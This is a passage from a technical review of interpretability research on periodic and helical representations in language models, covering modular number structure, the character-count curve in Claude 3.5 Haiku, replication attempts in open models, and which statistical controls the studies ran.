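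The first part of the theorem is slightly too strong. Suppose an embedding places 0, 2 and 4 at −2, 1 and 1, and places 1, 3 and 5 at 2, −1 and −1. Both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but labeling every positive position "even" still classifies four of the six numbers correctly. The claim holds for probes fitted by least squares or logistic regression, because when the averages are equal, the best fit gives the embedding zero weight. The second part of the theorem is unaffected.

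A low score on a linear probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing. The transformer scored 85.4% for *n* mod 10 but only 63.5% for *n* mod 5, even though the last digit determines the remainder after division by 5. The probe for *n* mod 5 has to group 2 with 7, which are on opposite sides of a circle of period 10. If the embedding contained only that circle, all five groups would have the same average and the probe would score at chance.

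### What the training text has to contain

To find out where the separable groups come from, Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered text or with a restricted view of the text. The peaks hardly changed in any version, but the probe scores at *T* = 10 changed a lot.

| What the transformer could learn from | Agreement above chance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in view at once | 77.2% |
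| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most two numbers in view at once | 53.0% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| One number in view at a time | 45.0% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Runs of numbers taken from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number redrawn at random from the overall frequencies | chance |

The last version, the frequency-only null, redraws every number from the same distribution, whether it was a price, a page number or a year. The text then gives no clue to what a number means, but it still shows how common each number is. A transformer trained on this text had nearly the same peaks as the original, but the probe recovered nothing. This is a stricter baseline than an untrained network because it keeps the architecture, optimiser and amount of training the same and removes only what the model could learn about numbers beyond their frequency.

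The versions in between show that several sources contribute. When the numbers are taken from other documents, they keep their order but lose the surrounding words, and the score falls to 28.8%. When only one number is in view at a time, the words remain but the other numbers disappear, and the score is 45.0%. Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3%, and vectors based on co-occurrence counts scored 27.1%. Text statistics alone therefore provide some of the modular structure, as with the ring of months, so a successful probe doesn't show that a model acquired the structure by doing arithmetic.

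In well-known language models, the peaks do accompany modular structure. Fu and colleagues also probed eight pre-trained models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and every one scored above 98% for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. GPT-2-XL scored 99.4% for the last digit, so Zhou and colleagues were right that its embeddings carry this information, though the peaks alone could not have shown it.

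Probes for the remainder after division by 7 serve as a control for these scores. A probe could memorise the remainders, because the embeddings have about as many dimensions as there are numbers, but the probes for 7 scored near or below chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.4%. Llama-3-8B scored 99.8% for division by 3, which the reported peaks alone would not have revealed because none of them has a period of 3.

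### Structure from addition itself

A model can also learn to separate numbers by remainder from addition problems alone, without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into blocks of three. The number embeddings developed periodic peaks, and probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 with nearly perfect accuracy. When the numbers had at most three digits, so that each number and each sum was a single token, neither result appeared reliably, and the outcome depended on the optimiser and the random seed.

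The difference arises because each block of a long sum wraps round at 1,000, whereas a sum that fits in one token never wraps. If the last blocks of two long numbers are 700 and 600, the last block of the answer is 300, because the extra thousand carries into the next block. The model therefore has to add modulo 1,000, and 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000. With numbers written in base 15 instead, the probes succeeded for moduli 3, 5 and 15.

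Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on sums up to 520, found no periodic peaks, and took this as a sign that pre-training is crucial. But every sum was a single token, so the task did not push the network to form periodic features. The later experiments suggest that pre-training was needed for single-token sums, but that training on sums of more than one token can produce the same structure without it.

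### Readable but not necessarily used

Even a perfect probe shows only that the remainder can be decoded. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a model does not necessarily use everything a probe can decode.

Ablation can show whether a model uses the information a probe reads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into SAE features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

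The same quantity can be shown to be both readable from a model's activations and used by the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) uses people's birth years in Llama-2-7B as a test case because one earlier study had shown that a linear probe can read them, and another had shown that changing them along a linear direction affects the model's output. For numbers in arithmetic, the evidence that models use the helix comes from patching it, not from the spectra that suggested its periods.

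Fu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a model uses the remainders. They fine-tuned the transformer trained on ordinary text and the one trained on redrawn numbers to add six- and nine-digit numbers. The first learned much faster. But redrawing the numbers had removed everything the second model could have learned about their meaning, including their size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders. A more specific test would delete from the first model only the directions that the probes read, delete an equal number of other directions from a copy of it, and compare how fast the two learn to add.

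## The curved character-count representation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A character's position in a line has no token of its own, unlike numbers and month names, which a model can learn something about from the words around them. To predict line breaks in a text of fixed width, a model has to work out how many characters the current line holds. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude 3.5 Haiku, studied how that model does this. They found that it represents character counts along a curve resembling a helix, and they traced how later parts of the network use this representation.

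The paper's main example is a passage with lines of at most 50 characters, a limit the model has to infer from the earlier lines because it is never stated. The last line so far ends in "called" and is 42 characters long. The next piece of text, " aluminum.", would add ten characters, including its space and full stop, and bring the line to 52. The model should therefore start a new line, and it gives the newline a probability of 0.79.

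For most measurements, the researchers removed the newlines from ordinary prose and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

### A curve of 150 counts

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985. The researchers point out that this doesn't mean the model stores the count along a single line. They searched a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers, and found ten features that respond to the count. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts grow. For most counts, two of the ten are active. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular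 place. Dictionaries of other sizes contained features with similar ranges.

The researchers then averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. The first six components captured 95% of the variance, and in the first three, the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix. Rebuilding the activations from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

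The 95% figure shows little more than that neighbouring counts have similar activations. PCA also finds smooth curves in random walks, and a calculation that isn't in the paper shows that a random walk of 150 points in a high-dimensional space would have about 91% of its variance in the first six components.

The curve also has ripples. As the gap between two counts grows, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise between precision and space. To keep 150 counts apart, each vector should resemble only its near neighbours, but that takes far more than six dimensions. The best approximation in a small space keeps only the slowest waves. Suppose the counts lay on a closed loop and the model kept a constant and two pairs of waves, all at equal strength. Two counts separated by an angle *x* would then have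 the similarity

(1 + 2 cos *x* + 2 cos 2*x*) / 5

This is 1 at 0°, zero at 72°, −0.25 at about 104° and 0.2 at 180°. The formula simplifies an example in the paper that compresses 150 dimensions to five. The researchers also got ripples from a simulation in which 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their near neighbours and repel the rest.

The researchers conclude that rippled curves are an optimal way to represent quantities like character count. Their argument explains why a model with few dimensions to spare would develop ripples, but any smooth ordered data gives ripples under PCA, so finding them is weak evidence that training produced an optimal code. GPT-2's learned position vectors, for example, form a helix that also has ripples. A more direct test would be to flatten the ripples, leave the rest of the curve in place and check whether line breaking gets worse, but the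 researchers report no such test.

### From the count to the line break

The count is useful only in comparison with the line width. Newline tokens carry a second curve, which represents the length of the line they ended. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two curves. A head decides how much attention to pay to an earlier token by transforming the vectors of both tokens and taking their dot product. If the count *i* sits at the angle *wi* on a circle and the width *k* at *wk*, a head can turn the count by a fixed angle *wε* and get the score

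cos *w*(*k* − *i* − *ε*)

The score is highest when *ε* characters remain, whatever the width. A head couldn't do this if each quantity were a single number, because the product of *i* and *k* grows with both.

The real curves are more complicated than circles, but Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found this kind of shift in the weights. The archival version of their paper gives the cosine similarities between probe vectors for counts and for widths. In the residual stream, each count best matches the width equal to it, with a cosine of only about 0.25. After a boundary head's transformation, each count best matches a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1. A random head in the same layer showed almost no structure.

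The first boundary head the researchers examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so one head is not enough to determine how many remain. Boundary heads usually come in sets of about three with different offsets, and their outputs sum to a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining. Two components account for 92% of the curve's variance.

About 90% of the way through the network, the model combines the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. The researchers averaged the activations for each number of characters remaining from 1 to 15, and separately for each next-token length from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages vary in nearly perpendicular directions. If one average from each set is added, a flat boundary separates the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

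On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position with a line break would score higher than one without in 91% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But line breaks happen near the edge, so a classifier that knew only the number of characters remaining would also do better than guessing. The researchers don't report that classifier's AUC, so it's hard to tell how much the word length adds.

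The researchers also found that five attention heads in layer 0 compute most of the count. One of them attends to the previous newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and during that stretch its output favors counts between 5 and 20. Later it attends to recent tokens instead and defaults to a count of about 40, which it lowers if those tokens are short and raises if they are long. The other heads do the same with different offsets. Each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, and only their sum is curved. The five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

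### What the interventions tested

The paper contains five causal tests. It states the starting probability, 0.79, but shows the sizes of the effects only in charts.

| Change | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the count subspace to zero in one early layer | Random subspace of equal dimension | Large rise in loss only where the next token was a newline |
| Replace the count of 42 with other counts, within six dimensions | The same replacement with the full average vectors | Six dimensions were enough to change the line break |
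| Set the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining to zero | Random subspace, as in the first test | Large rise in loss only where the next token was a newline |
| Replace the number of characters remaining | The unchanged prompt | Changed the probability of a newline |
| Insert "@@" into the prompt | 180 different two-character strings | Most had a moderate effect, and a few strings related to code had a large one |

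A random subspace is an easy control to beat, so the comparison between kinds of token is more useful. If the ablation had damaged the model generally, its predictions of ordinary words would have worsened too. But the same directions might also carry other information that matters for newlines, such as whether the text has a fixed width.

The replacement test deals with this better because it changes the count to a particular value. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the original count and added the average for another count *c*, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They did this in three neighbouring early layers at the last two tokens, "also" and "called", keeping the counts at those tokens six characters apart. With a limit of 50 and a word that needs ten characters, the model should stop breaking the line once *c* is 40 or less. The weakness is that both replacement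 tests used only the "aluminum" prompt.

These tests support the claim that the model uses the count and the number of characters remaining. The rotation by the boundary heads, the flat boundary in the final decision and the head-by-head account of counting rest on descriptive evidence from weights, probes and attention patterns. The evidence for the rotation is unusually direct because the researchers could read the shift from the matrices that compute the attention scores, whereas the method Llama uses for months had to be inferred from its results. But the researchers didn't remove a boundary head or change its offset. Changing the offset by three characters, for example, should make the model break its lines too early or too late by a predictable amount.

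The inserted strings come closest to testing the counting heads. The researchers noticed that some of these heads, which normally attend to the previous newline, attend to "@@" in git diffs (lists of changes to source code). There, "@@" marks a place where a line count might sensibly restart. They therefore expected "@@" in ordinary prose to draw these heads' attention away from the newline. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line length, the heads did attend to it, and the newline prediction failed.

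Most of the 180 strings the researchers tried left the newline as the top prediction. The few with large effects included ">>" and "}}". Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower the newline's probability more. "@@" also misled the model when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter.

The researchers predicted this failure from the mechanism, which is some evidence for their explanation. However, strings like these are also typical of code, where the model may expect different line breaks for reasons unrelated to counting. The researchers could have separated the two explanations by keeping the "@@" in the prompt, restoring the heads' original attention and checking whether the newline came back.

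The researchers report neither a shuffled-order control nor an untrained model. The missing shuffle matters little for the curve, because 150 points would practically never line up in order by chance. For the probe's R² of 0.985, an untrained model would be a more informative control, as would a probe given only the number of tokens since the newline. Tokens average about 4.5 characters, so the token count alone predicts the character count fairly well. The researchers describe attention heads that adjust for token length, which suggests that the model does better than this, but they don't report by how much.

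They also don't test whether points between two neighbouring counts mean anything, as Gupta and colleagues did for the weekday ring. That test matters less here because real text produces every count along the curve. Probe estimates of the count are also off by about five characters, so the model can hardly distinguish 42 from 43, let alone from 42.5.

### Attempts to repeat it in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. Sinii and Balagansky looked for the same curve in models with public weights in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), a web report from the company T-Tech that is not peer-reviewed. Sinii's earlier web note, *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), is an unfinished draft with a PCA plot for Llama-3.1-8B and placeholder text instead of findings.

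For the full report, Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents to 150 characters per line and fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer. The table gives the results at each model's best layer. Where the report doesn't state a newline accuracy for a specific model, the table shows the range for that model's family.

| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components | Newlines predicted correctly |
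|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% | 63.9–75.1% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% | 12.3–19.7% |

The stronger models had smooth curves ordered by character count. Sparse autoencoders for Llama and Gemma-2 also contained features that peak at different counts, much like the ten in Haiku. A random walk of 150 points would have about 83% of its variance in its top three principal components, and every model except GPT-2 has a share well above that.

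GPT-2 is close to a negative control, since it predicts newlines badly and has the least coherent curve. Even its largest version, GPT-2-XL, reached only 19.7% newline accuracy, far below the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data matters more than model size. The probe's R² is a poor guide to how well a model predicts newlines, since Pythia-160m has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-410m but gets little more than half as many newlines right.

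Unlike in Haiku, the probes did best in layers 3 to 18 and never in the first two, and three components usually held as much of the variance as six did in Haiku. These differences may come partly from the data. Gurnee and colleagues mixed many line widths, but Sinii and Balagansky used only one, 150 characters, so the number of characters remaining was always 150 minus the count. A probe for one quantity is therefore also a probe for the other, and the curve in a middle layer could represent either.

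Using a single line width also undermines another result. T-Tech's web version of the report fits a rotation to the first two components and finds a period of about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, which it says matches the line length. But any curve that makes nearly one full turn over 150 positions will have a period near 150. Even the plain arch that PCA finds in ordered data would have a calculated period of roughly 170 to 185 characters, assuming the second wave's amplitude is 50–100% of the first's. Repeating the fit with 80-character lines would show whether the period changes with line width.

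Sinii and Balagansky ran no interventions and call their probing "correlational rather than causal". Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on Llama-3.1-8B in a preprint, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They also found the curve most clearly at layer 5, with a probe R² of 0.86 and 96.8% of the variance in three components. Deleting these components sharply increased line-breaking error at every width tested, while deleting three random dimensions had little or no effect. This repeats the Haiku ablation in a second model, with the same weak control.

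Todd and colleagues' main experiment tested whether moving the model's activations closer to an ideal helix improves its performance on the task. For widths up to 300, the original Llama missed the correct position of a line break by 13.5 characters on average. Fine-tuning it on correct newlines reduced the error to 4.6. They then fine-tuned another copy only to move its layer 5 activations towards an ideal helix, without any training signal from its predictions. The error still fell to 7.3, and the share of variance that an ideal helix explains rose from 0.69 to 0.93.

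They present this as support for the earlier accounts of how the model counts. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, its error hardly changed, falling from 13.5 to 12.9. So noise in those coordinates doesn't seem to cause most of the original model's mistakes, and training towards the helix must also have changed something outside it.

The same thing happened with month arithmetic, where training on ideal circles raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the circles alone raised it only to 37.3%. The main text doesn't compare the helix with a scrambled target, which would test whether the improvement from training depends on the correct shape.

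In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, a paper listed by the ICML machine learning conference, Bassi and Tomar tested whether the account extends to other ordered quantities. They looked at bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. Activation patching confirmed that the subspaces they found carry task-relevant information. The representations were one-dimensional curves tiled by features when the model could read the quantity from the current token, but they had more dimensions or no coherent shape when it had to combine information from several positions.

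A character count also has to be added up over many tokens, so Haiku's clean curve is an exception to this pattern. The rotation by attention heads also varied. For indentation, it was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen than in the Gemma models. Qwen's heads kept the indentation values in order, but mostly did not do so for the size of numbers.

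## Which controls each study ran and which are now common

Studies of circles and helices rarely run the same controls, so their results are hard to compare directly. For example, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their number helix against scrambled numbers and against PCA, while Gurnee and colleagues tested their character-count curve against random subspaces. The table below compares 14 studies, with the ten published since the start of 2025 at the bottom.

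"Yes" means the researchers ran the control, "partly" means they ran a weaker version, and "no" means the paper lacks it. "Not found" means no report of the control has turned up, though it could be in an appendix or in released code, so the totals in the last row are minimums. A study counts as testing held-out values only if it fits on some days or numbers and tests on others. New sentences or new pairs of familiar numbers count as "partly". A random direction or subspace counts as a control only if it goes through the same intervention as the claimed shape.

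| Study | Held-out values | Shuffled order | PCA of equal dimension | Random direction of equal size | Ablation | Patching or steering | Untrained or simpler model | Correction for best layer or plane | Natural-text occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | partly | not found | not found | partly | yes | not found | partly | not found | n/a |
| Engels and colleagues | not found | no | partly | no | partly | yes | not found | not found | partly |
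| Zhou and colleagues | partly | not found | not found | no | yes | not found | partly | not found | not found |
| Levy and Geva | yes | partly | not found | not found | not found | yes | not found | partly | not found |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | yes | yes | yes | not found | yes | yes | not found | partly | not found |
| Gurnee and colleagues | not found | no | not found | yes | yes | yes | no | not found | partly |
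| Karkada and colleagues | yes | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | yes | not found | not found |
| Prieto and colleagues | not found | not found | not found | not found | partly | not found | yes | not found | not found |
| *Convergent Evolution* | yes | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | yes | not found | not found |
| Feucht and colleagues | partly | not found | not found | partly | yes | yes | not found | not found | not found |
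| Wurgaft and colleagues | not found | not found | not found | not found | not found | yes | not found | not found | not found |
| Sinii and Balagansky | not found | not found | not found | no | no | no | not found | not found | partly |
| Todd and colleagues | not found | not found | not found | yes | yes | yes | not found | not found | not found |
| Gupta and colleagues | partly | partly | not found | yes | not found | yes | not found | partly | yes |
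| **Last ten studies** | 3 yes, 2 partly | 1 yes, 1 partly | 1 yes | 3 yes, 1 partly | 4 yes, 1 partly | 6 yes | 3 yes | 0 yes, 2 partly | 1 yes, 2 partly |

Some of the "partly" cells need explaining. Levy and Geva's fits in other number bases partly serve as a shuffled-order control, because they give the numbers the wrong labels. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported each alternative to the helix at its own best layer, so choosing the best layer didn't favour the helix. Engels and colleagues found "weekend" on an arc of Mistral's ring but didn't search the arcs systematically.

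Counting the "yes" cells in a row would be a poor way to grade a study, because not every control suits every study. A shuffle would add little for a curve of 150 character counts, and steering can't be tested on a table of word vectors, which produces no answers.

### What recent studies have in common

The last ten studies are a small, non-random sample. Each makes or tests a prominent claim about a circle, a helix or a curve of numbers. They leave out most of the wider work on representation manifolds, such as the papers on colour and on models' beliefs that Gupta and colleagues cite, so they can't show how common a control is in that work.

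Patching or steering is the only control that appears in more than half of the sampled studies. Four studies used ablation. Held-out values, matched random directions and simpler models each appear in three. Only one study ran a full shuffled-order control, one compared its shape with a PCA subspace of equal dimension, and one searched natural text for activations between the known values. None fully corrected for choosing the best layer or plane.

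Three studies used a simpler model and six others used patching or steering, but none did both. The evidence that word statistics can produce a ring of months therefore comes from different papers, models and prompts than the evidence that a model uses such a ring. A single study could run both tests on the same activations, for example by patching in a month circle taken from word vectors.

The shuffled-order control is rare, even though it takes little computation. For a weekday probe, it means solving 360 small regressions, one for each circular order of the days, which is far less work than the patching experiments that most of these studies ran.

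Failing to correct for choosing the best layer matters more in some studies than in others. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 16 subspace sizes and reported the one that did best on 512 test pairs. If those pairs were independent, chance would typically move a score of 95% by about one point, and picking the best of 16 equally good sizes would add about 1.7 points (a calculation that isn't in the paper). The true figure is probably higher for weekdays, where the pairs reuse only 70 prompts. Even so, this effect is small compared with the drop of about 80 points that the researchers found for the starting month at layer 18. Selection is more of a problem for a probe's R², because wrong orders can also score close to 1.

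### Shifting each neuron separately

Neuroscientists also look for rings, for example in the activity of brain cells that track which way an animal is facing. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a software toolkit that includes a null baseline in this search. The toolkit treats the activity of all recorded neurons at one moment as a point, then uses a method called persistent homology to look for loops among the points. The method connects all points closer together than some distance and gradually increases that distance. Points on a ring first connect into a loop, which later fills in as links form across the middle. A loop that survives over a wide range of distances suggests a ring.

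The method works with seven points, at least in the ideal case. If the days sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days connect at a distance of 0.87, and the loop lasts until the distance reaches 1.95, when every day connects to every other. The paper doesn't include this calculation.

He and colleagues warn that uneven sampling, correlated firing and the PCA step can also produce long-lived loops. To estimate how long a loop could last without a real ring, the toolkit shifts each neuron's recording in time by a different random amount. This preserves each neuron's firing rates and rhythm but changes its timing relative to the others. The toolkit then reruns the whole analysis, including the PCA, and records the longest-lived loop. The researchers consider 50 such shuffles enough for screening but recommend more for stronger claims.

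In a language model, the coordinates of the activation would replace neurons, and the day of the week would replace time. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, and each coordinate has one average per day of the week. The direct adaptation would shift each coordinate's seven averages around the week by a random number of days, then repeat the PCA and the search for loops.

This version would fail for a seven-day circle because the shifts don't destroy the ring. A coordinate that rises and falls once a week still does so after a shift, but peaks on a different day, so the total strength of the weekly wave across all coordinates doesn't change. With thousands of coordinates, the shifts even make the ring more regular, because the similarity between two days comes to depend only on the gap between them, which is the symmetry from which Karkada and colleagues derived a circle. A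 real weekday ring would therefore look no better than its null baseline. Recordings of an animal avoid this problem because the animal turns its head irregularly over thousands of moments, so shifting the neurons' activity disrupts their relative timing.

The toolkit's second null baseline suits days of the week better. For maps of where neurons fire in space, it keeps the set of visited locations fixed and shuffles each neuron's values among them. The equivalent for days is to shuffle each coordinate's seven averages among the days, separately for each coordinate. With thousands of coordinates, this leaves the seven days nearly equidistant from one another, so no long-lived loop can form.

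That baseline is easy to beat. Persistent homology doesn't use the points' labels, so the test could show only that the coordinates vary together in a loop. An analyst would still need a shuffled-order control to show that the loop follows the calendar. Recording more sentences would add points but wouldn't remove this limit, because activations from natural text gather in seven clusters once the shared effect of context is removed, as Gupta and colleagues found.

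### One shuffle for every layer

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) corrects for choosing the best layer. It examines the claim that large networks come to represent the world in similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. Researchers often test this by comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score. In simulations with unrelated random data, the best match was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Checking each pair of layers against its own null baseline didn't remove the inflation.

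Their remedy shuffles the data once and then repeats the entire search:

1. Score every pair of layers and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle which inputs in one model match which inputs in the other, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Score every pair again and keep the new highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a shuffled maximum is at least as high as the original one.

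Using the same shuffle for every layer preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers, so many nearly identical layers don't count as many separate chances. The correction changed the conclusions when Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of whether two models agree on each item's nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85.

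For a weekday circle, the shuffle would reassign the day names. The analyst would fit the calendar circle at every layer and in every plane considered, and keep the best score. They would then repeat the search for each of the other 359 circular orders, keeping the order the same across layers. The p-value would be the share of all 360 orders, including the calendar, whose best score is at least as high as the calendar's.

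The five-component probe that Engels and colleagues used shows why this matters. Suppose the five components contain only differences between days and miss one random direction of the six. At a single layer, about one order in 20 would then reach an R² of 0.987. If the analyst took the best of 32 independent layers, the score that one order in 20 could reach would rise to 0.9996. If all 32 layers were identical, it would stay at 0.987. Real layers fall somewhere in between, and the shuffles find the right threshold without anyone having to estimate how similar the layers are. (These figures come from a calculation that is in neither paper.)

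The usual alternative is a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 128 plots, it would lower a threshold of 5% to 0.04%. No weekday ring could pass, because the smallest possible p-value with seven days is 1/360, or 0.28%. Repeating the search with each order of the days makes a significant result possible.

### Where seven days are too few

The p-value floor of 0.28% still limits how many separate claims an analyst can make about weekdays. With a Bonferroni correction across models or prompts, even a perfect ring can't pass the 5% threshold if there are more than 18 tests. The twelve months have almost 20 million circular orders, so their lowest p-value depends only on how many shuffles the analyst runs.

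Searching more planes can raise the lowest possible p-value. If equal gaps between days give equal similarity, as they do for months, the six components form three rings that complete one, two and three cycles a week, each with the days in a different order. An analyst who searched all three planes would then find two wrong orders that fit as well as the calendar order, so the p-value could not fall below 3/360, or 0.83%.

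The days are also not interchangeable. Gröger and colleagues point out that their guarantee assumes interchangeable samples and that grouped data need restricted shuffles. Saturday and Sunday may resemble each other because both belong to the weekend. A stricter test would compare the calendar only with the 120 orders that keep those two days together, so the lowest possible p-value would again be 0.83%. Repeated sentences also need restricted shuffles. All sentences about Monday have to receive the same new label, so even 50,000 sentences allow only 360 orders.

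Published results for Llama already give the outcome of one such test. Gupta and colleagues fitted a weekday ring at each of the 27 layers from 2 to 28 and found calendar order at every one. If each order's score is the number of layers at which it gives the shortest tour through the seven days, calendar order scores 27 and every other order scores zero. Calendar order therefore ranks first of 360 orders, with a p-value of 0.28% (the researchers don't report this figure). The result doesn't depend on choosing a plane or picking the best of those layers.

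The same procedure would work for patches fitted to scrambled weeks, but it would take more computation. Repeating the 294 weekday patches of Engels and colleagues at 32 layers for all 360 orders would take about 3.4 million patched runs. Using the calendar order and a random sample of 99 wrong orders would take about 940,000 and could still give a p-value as low as 0.01.
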